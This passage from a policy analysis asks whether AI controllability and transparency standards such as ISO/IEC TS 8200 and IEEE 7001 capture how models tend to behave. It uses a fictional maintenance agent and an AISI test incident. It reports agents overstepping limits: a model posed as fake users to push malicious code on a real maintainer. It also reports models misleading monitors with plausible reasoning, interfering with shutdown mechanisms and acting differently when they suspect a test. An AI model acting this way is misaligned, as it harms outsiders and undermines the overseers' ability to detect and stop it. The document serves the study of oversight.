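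Conflicts between principles are a larger problem. OpenAI's specification from December 2025 had more than 30 principles, and Chan counts over 800 pairs that could conflict. For example, "be honest" conflicts with "withhold dangerous information" when an honest answer would explain how to make a bomb. Chan proposes covering only the conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk.

A specification of this kind describes what the developer intends, so a model's behaviour can depart from even an excellent one. The specification still gives people something to compare that behaviour with. Chan gives the example of a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew after the model flattered users in ways that conflicted with the intended behaviour. TS 8200 has no equivalent for conduct. Its states describe what a system is doing, such as lifting a shelf, and an agent can be "working" whether or not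 it reports its results truthfully.

### Could a standard go further?

Standards bodies are starting to work on tests for general-purpose AI. In April 2026 Singapore announced a proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. SC 42, the committee behind TS 8200, planned to discuss it that month. Red teaming could reveal deception or resistance to correction, so this project may address how a model tends to behave more directly than TS 8200 does. But the announced proposal is about how to test, so the standard probably won't set an acceptable rate for either behavior.

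A standard test method would help even without a standard threshold. Developers can currently choose both their own tests and their own thresholds. A shared test would let the AI Office compare two developers' results, and signatories of the EU Code may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.

Product standards may be slow to adopt tests for power-seeking, because these tests are still closer to research than to established practice. In prEN 18228, "state of the art" means generally accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research, whereas in the Code it means the forefront of research, beyond best practice. A provider that followed prEN 18228 could therefore argue that it didn't have to run the tests, but a signatory of the Code would find that argument much harder to make.

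### A gap or a sensible limit?

There is a good case for leaving propensities out of TS 8200 and IEEE 7001, which are written for products and the information that comes with them. The maker of a warehouse robot may build it on another company's model, and would have little chance of finding out whether that model deceives people in other settings. The model's developer has far better access. The Code follows this division, since its safety chapter applies to providers of models and not to providers of AI systems.

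The ISO and IEC drafting rules are another reason for restraint, because they don't allow requirements that nobody can verify. "The model shall not seek power" would be such a requirement until people agree on a test for it. A vague requirement could also do harm if companies advertised that their models met it.

And a control that is truly external, such as the mechanical governor in a lift, should work whatever the AI tends to do.

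This last argument is the strongest, but it assumes that the AI cannot affect the control. That holds for the lift, but less clearly for an AI agent that has an administrator's password for the server running its stop function. Whether the stop works may then depend on the agent's propensity to leave it alone. TS 8200 is meant to help an outside agent ensure that a system behaves as expected, so omitting propensities leaves a gap here even by the standard's own aims.

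ISO and IEC could narrow the gap without measuring propensities if TS 8200 required a developer to list every control that the AI part can change, disable or persuade someone not to use. An assessor can check such a list by looking at permissions and trying them out. A buyer would then know which controls to ask about when seeking evidence of the model's behaviour. If the model's developer has signed the Code, some of that evidence may be public, because signatories publish summaries of their risk assessments where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

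## What could an AI agent that met these standards still do?

An AI agent that met these standards could still harm people through channels its owner had deliberately left open, such as email or a public website. The standards cover whether people can watch, stop and question a system, but an agent that allows all of this can still tend to act badly when nobody is checking.

Suppose a small company sells booking software to dentists and, in 2026, buys an AI agent called Mender to maintain it. Mender and all the figures about it are fictional. Mender fixes bugs, updates the free code libraries the software uses, and reports to a programmer called Ana. Its vendor built it on a larger developer's language model. It has internet access, a stop button, full logs and a "why did you do that?" function. It asks Ana for permission before it deletes data, spends money or changes the software dentists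 are using. It doesn't ask before it reads a website, fills in a form or posts a comment, because it does these things all day and nobody would buy an agent that asked every time.

### Mender and the two conditions of TS 8200

The vendor designed Mender as a finite state machine, which ISO/IEC define as a model with a finite number of states and transitions between them. Mender can be idle, working, waiting for permission, stopped or disconnected. A dashboard shows Ana the state, the current task and a live log. The stop button is part of a separate program that ends Mender's process and cancels its passwords for the company's systems. In 200 trials across all the states, this never took more than two seconds.

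Mender therefore meets both conditions in clause 5.1. Ana can see its state, and her instructions change that state.

An assessor might still be unsure what the states mean. The "working" state covers both repairing a calendar and arguing with a stranger on a public forum. By definition, a safe state doesn't lead to unwanted consequences, so whether "working" is safe depends on what Mender is about to do, which the dashboard doesn't show. The vendor would surely label it safe anyway, because otherwise Ana would have to stop Mender whenever it started a task.

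Stopping Mender isn't automatically safe either. If Ana presses the button while it is converting 40,000 appointments to a new format, some may become unreadable. The vendor has added a routine that restores the old version, but it can't recall emails that have already been sent.

The introduction to ISO/IEC TS 8200 describes a spectrum of systems from no external control to direct control. Mender is near both ends, because Ana directly controls what it deletes but has little control over what it posts. Calling Mender "controllable" as a whole hides that difference.

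### Mender's IEEE 7001 assessment

The levels below follow the 2021 wording for robots, adapted to software where necessary.

| Group | Clear entries | Judgement calls |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Level 3, because the "why" function exists. Not level 2, because there is no interactive training | Is the manual good enough for level 1? Does answering "what would you do if ...?" in ordinary chat count as level 4? |
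| General public | Not level 2, because outsiders get no information about the data Mender stores | Does "automated assistant" at the foot of its emails earn level 1 if its forum comments have no such label? |
| Certification agencies | Level 1, for a technical specification and test reports. Not level 3, because there is no simulation | Can the vendor describe and validate the system well enough for level 2 when another company trained the model? |
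| Accident investigators | Level 2, for stored copies of every page Mender saw and a dated log of inputs, commands and outputs | Does an open format for server logs satisfy level 3? Does the model's written reasoning count as the reasons that level 4 requires? |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | Level 1, for certified quality management. Not level 3, because the vendor has no process for ethical governance | Is a two-page ethical risk assessment enough for level 2? |

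Mender's level for investigators depends heavily on the judgement calls. A strict assessor would give it level 2 and a generous one level 4, even if they agreed on every fact about the logs. The generous assessor has to assume that the model's written reasoning contains its real reasons, and experiments on whether models explain themselves faithfully give good grounds to doubt that.

The vendor could correctly advertise that Mender complies with IEEE 7001, since the draft's rule asks for level 1 for only one group.

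None of these entries helps Ana predict what Mender will do when someone else is holding up its task. Suppose the booking software crashes because of a fault in a free library that a volunteer maintains. Mender writes a fix and sends it to the volunteer, who doesn't reply. Mender could wait, tell Ana, or invent three annoyed users who demand that the volunteer accept the fix. It could do any of these without Ana's permission, and the dashboard would show "working" while Mender posted as the invented users. Anyone who read the log would find an accurate record of the invented users.

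### The July 2026 incident

A real model did something similar, and worse, in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced models. In this hacking exercise, agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

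In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The agents didn't break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

This was partly because AISI had misconfigured some exercises, so that an agent would think there was no legitimate solution. This probably encouraged it to look for illegitimate ones. But in other runs an agent had the instructions it needed and still behaved this way.

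Another possible excuse is that Mythos 5 thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, since it referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They simulated the moment before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

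When asked, the same model could often recognise the problem. As the researchers added information, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the attack would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. Most of the other models they tested also attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm.

Mythos 5 gave poor reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it pointed to a project file with instructions for an AI coding tool, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign of an invented world. All the errors of this kind supported continuing the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its tasks, but they had no detailed information about the training.

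Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day in October. It reported unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two analyses, which both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model and that newer ones behaved much better. Anthropic suggested that better training may have helped, while AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models had realised they were being tested.

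### Which clauses would have helped?

Nobody appears to have assessed AISI's set-up against TS 8200 or IEEE 7001, so this is a thought experiment. It isn't a criticism of the standards' drafters, who weren't writing rules for hacking tests.

| Provision | Flag the conduct beforehand? | Help to stop it? | Help to investigate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS 8200: control points, including a stop | No | Yes, once someone knew | No |
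| TS 8200: observable states | Only with a separate state for contacting outsiders | Only with such a state | A little |
| IEEE 7001: identification to the public (level 1) | No | No | Yes, as a rule the agent broke |
| IEEE 7001: "why" function (level 3 for users) | No | Probably not | A little |
| IEEE 7001: logs for investigators | No | Only if someone reads them in time | Yes |
| Draft European standard on oversight: risk scenarios and reaction time | Possibly | Possibly | No |

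The conduct most clearly violates the rule on identification, because a system that poses as several people is hiding that it is an autonomous system. But an assessor who checked for compliance beforehand would have looked for a label, and a label doesn't stop an agent from opening an account under another name.

A "why" function would probably have produced the same bad reasons about a simulated maintainer, which sounded plausible enough to mislead a busy supervisor. It would have been better to ask, preferably of another model, whether the next step could harm a real person. The other models in AISI's main comparison consistently said that it would. A permission prompt could automatically trigger this query to a second model, although nobody has shown that this would work outside the experiment.

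The most helpful part of TS 8200 might have been its idea of a span of control, the set of control points that serves a given purpose. An assessor could have asked which controls would cut an agent off from strangers without stopping the exercise. AISI lacked fine-grained network controls in its cyber exercises and is now building them.

The draft European standard is the most likely to have given a warning beforehand, because its first step is to identify scenarios in which something could go wrong. This would have worked only if somebody had thought of the right scenario. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

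### From interface to propensity

The argument that passing these standards says little about a model's tendencies has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The standards check interfaces and records, such as stop functions, explanations and logs.
2. A system can have all of these and still tend to act badly through channels that it may use.
3. So passing doesn't put an upper limit on how often the system acts badly.

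The first premise is slightly too simple, because stop tests show how a system tends to respond to being stopped, though they don't measure its other tendencies.

AISI's follow-up experiment supports the second premise. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none.

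Suppose Mender's vendor replaces Opus 5 with Mythos 5. The dashboard, stop button, permission prompts and log format stay the same, so an assessor would have no reason to change any of the clear entries in the table. If Mender behaved as these models did in AISI's exercises, it would attack outsiders sixty times as often as before. The increase would probably be smaller when Mender was maintaining booking software, because the researchers tested only hacking exercises, but Ana couldn't tell from the assessment whether it was.

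Meeting these standards may still be useful evidence about an agent, since a vendor that is careful with its logs may well be careful in choosing its model. That link would come from vendors' habits rather than the standards' requirements, and someone would have to check whether it exists.

### Does an external stop make propensity irrelevant?

The best reply is that a stop mechanism outside the model works regardless of the model's goals. If a separate program can end Mender's process and cancel its passwords, Ana can stop Mender without knowing whether it is honest.

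The July incident partly supports this reply. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, without needing the agents' cooperation. AISI (2026) similarly concluded in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The reply is right about anything that the outer mechanism can reach and that someone notices in time.

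The hard part is noticing unsanctioned actions in time. These took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and found them because its general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. XenoSpectrum reports that in the worst run Mythos 5 kept going until it used up its token limit, the maximum amount of text it could process. If so, the run ended by itself and no stop mechanism interrupted it.

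A rough formula shows why this matters:

harmful actions before the stop = actions per minute × share that are harmful × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop).

Suppose Mender takes 10 actions a minute, one in 10,000 of them is harmful, and Ana notices after three days, or 4,320 minutes. By then Mender has taken 10 × 0.0001 × 4,320 ≈ 4 harmful actions. The two seconds the stop takes add almost nothing. If one action in 100 is harmful, the total is 432. The stop button lets Ana end the problem once she knows about it, but the harm done by then depends on how often the model takes harmful actions. A worse model might also be caught sooner, which would reduce the difference.

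Detection can take much longer than three days. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the relevant ones, and a later search covered about 481 million. The system would have deserved a grade for keeping logs, since they existed all along, but nobody had searched the right ones.

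Automatic monitors could read logs sooner, but a model's bad reasoning can mislead them too. In one of Anthropic's cases, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning made them look justified.

Some actions also can't be undone. By the time Ana stops Mender, the volunteer has already read the messages from the invented users. After the July test, AISI had to work with GitHub, the website that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people it had contacted. If the maintainer had accepted the code, other people might have installed it before anyone stopped the agent.

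Finally, stopping an agent may not stop what it has started outside the controller's reach. AISI hasn't reported that any model copied itself in July, but one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them, so ending the first run wouldn't have ended its effects. Mender could create the same problem innocently. If it rents a second server and schedules a nightly update there, Ana's stop button will end the process on the first server, but the updates will continue, and so would any copy of Mender on the second server.

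### Would the agent leave the stop alone?

The reply also holds only if the agent can't or won't interfere with the mechanism. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in 2025 that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when told not to. The tasks were artificial and companies have since replaced the models, so the rates are weak evidence of how Mender would behave, but the experiments do show that an assessor shouldn't take compliance for granted.

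The three trials in which Mythos 5 ignored a note not to attack support the same conclusion, although a note in a model's own summary is weaker than an order from its user. An instruction that the model must carry out itself is a request, and whether it works depends on the model's propensities. Ending the process from outside doesn't depend on them, provided that the agent can't access the program used to end it. Mender's vendor should therefore test the two methods separately and report only the external one as a stop function.

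An assessor could try to measure propensities directly, as AISI did with its 100 exercises. Opus 5.5 attacked in none of 300 runs, so the 3 ÷ *n* rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on its attack rate. But AISI ran each exercise three times, and if runs of the same exercise tend to have the same outcome, the bound is closer to 3%. Either figure is more informative about conduct than anything in Mender's assessment.

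But it applies to exercises like these, and to a model that may suspect a test. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment (whether it behaves as intended). Newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real. GPT-6 Astra raised a different problem, because it correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it might behave better with real ones.

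A low score can also reflect a lack of ability. When GPT-5.5 didn't attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task. So its score of zero is weaker evidence of good intentions than the same score from Opus 5.5, and a more capable successor with the same tendencies could score worse.

An agent that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't always behave better. If it wrongly thinks no real people are involved, it may take less care, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models showed this suspicion in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work was real. They recommend that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

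### Starting from failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that starts from the ways control could fail. It treats a system, including its people, as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. On their account, people have lost control when a system operates outside its safety constraints, the limits it must stay within to be safe.

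In July, the agents' machines could still receive and carry out a stop command, so they weren't out of control as TS 8200 defines it. But in STPA's terms control had already failed, because the agents were acting against strangers and nobody had stopped them. STPA's description seems closer to what people would mean by losing control.

An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For Mender, one loss is damage to another person's software, and the hazard is that Mender acts on a project without its owner's agreement. The analyst then draws the control structure. Ana commands Mender through instructions, permissions and the stop button, Mender acts on websites and code, and Ana gets feedback from the dashboard and the log. The next step is to ask how each command could be unsafe, using four standard possibilities:

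| How a command can be unsafe | Example with Mender |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Ana doesn't press stop, because the dashboard says "working" |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | Ana approves a change after reading a false reason for it |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Ana presses stop after Mender has written to the volunteer |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The stop covers one server while a scheduled job runs on another |

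The last step is to work out why each of these could happen. Often the controller has a wrong picture of what the system is doing, which STPA calls a flawed process model. AISI expected its agents to use the internet to download tools and didn't anticipate that they would contact strangers. Barrett and colleagues also point out that an AI can be a controller while being controlled by people. This was the case in July, when Mythos 5 made decisions using its own flawed process model, in which the maintainer wasn't real.

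STPA is useful here because it can identify hazards even when nothing is broken. Barrett and colleagues stress that a whole system may be hazardous even if each AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it to. With a checklist, an analyst would record that Mender has a log and a stop button, whereas with STPA the analyst would ask whether Ana would learn about the invented users before the volunteer did.

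Barrett and colleagues don't try to address alignment, and they leave systems with several AI agents to future work, so their framework doesn't yet cover agents that reuse each other's accounts. STPA also doesn't estimate how often a model will misbehave, so an analyst would still have to test the model to find out whether Mender would invent users once a year or once a day.

For Mender, the analysis would probably lead to a new permission prompt requiring Ana to approve any new account and the first message to anyone outside the company. If that came to five requests a day, she could read each one properly. A separate program would have to block unapproved messages, since otherwise the rule would work only if Mender requested approval every time.
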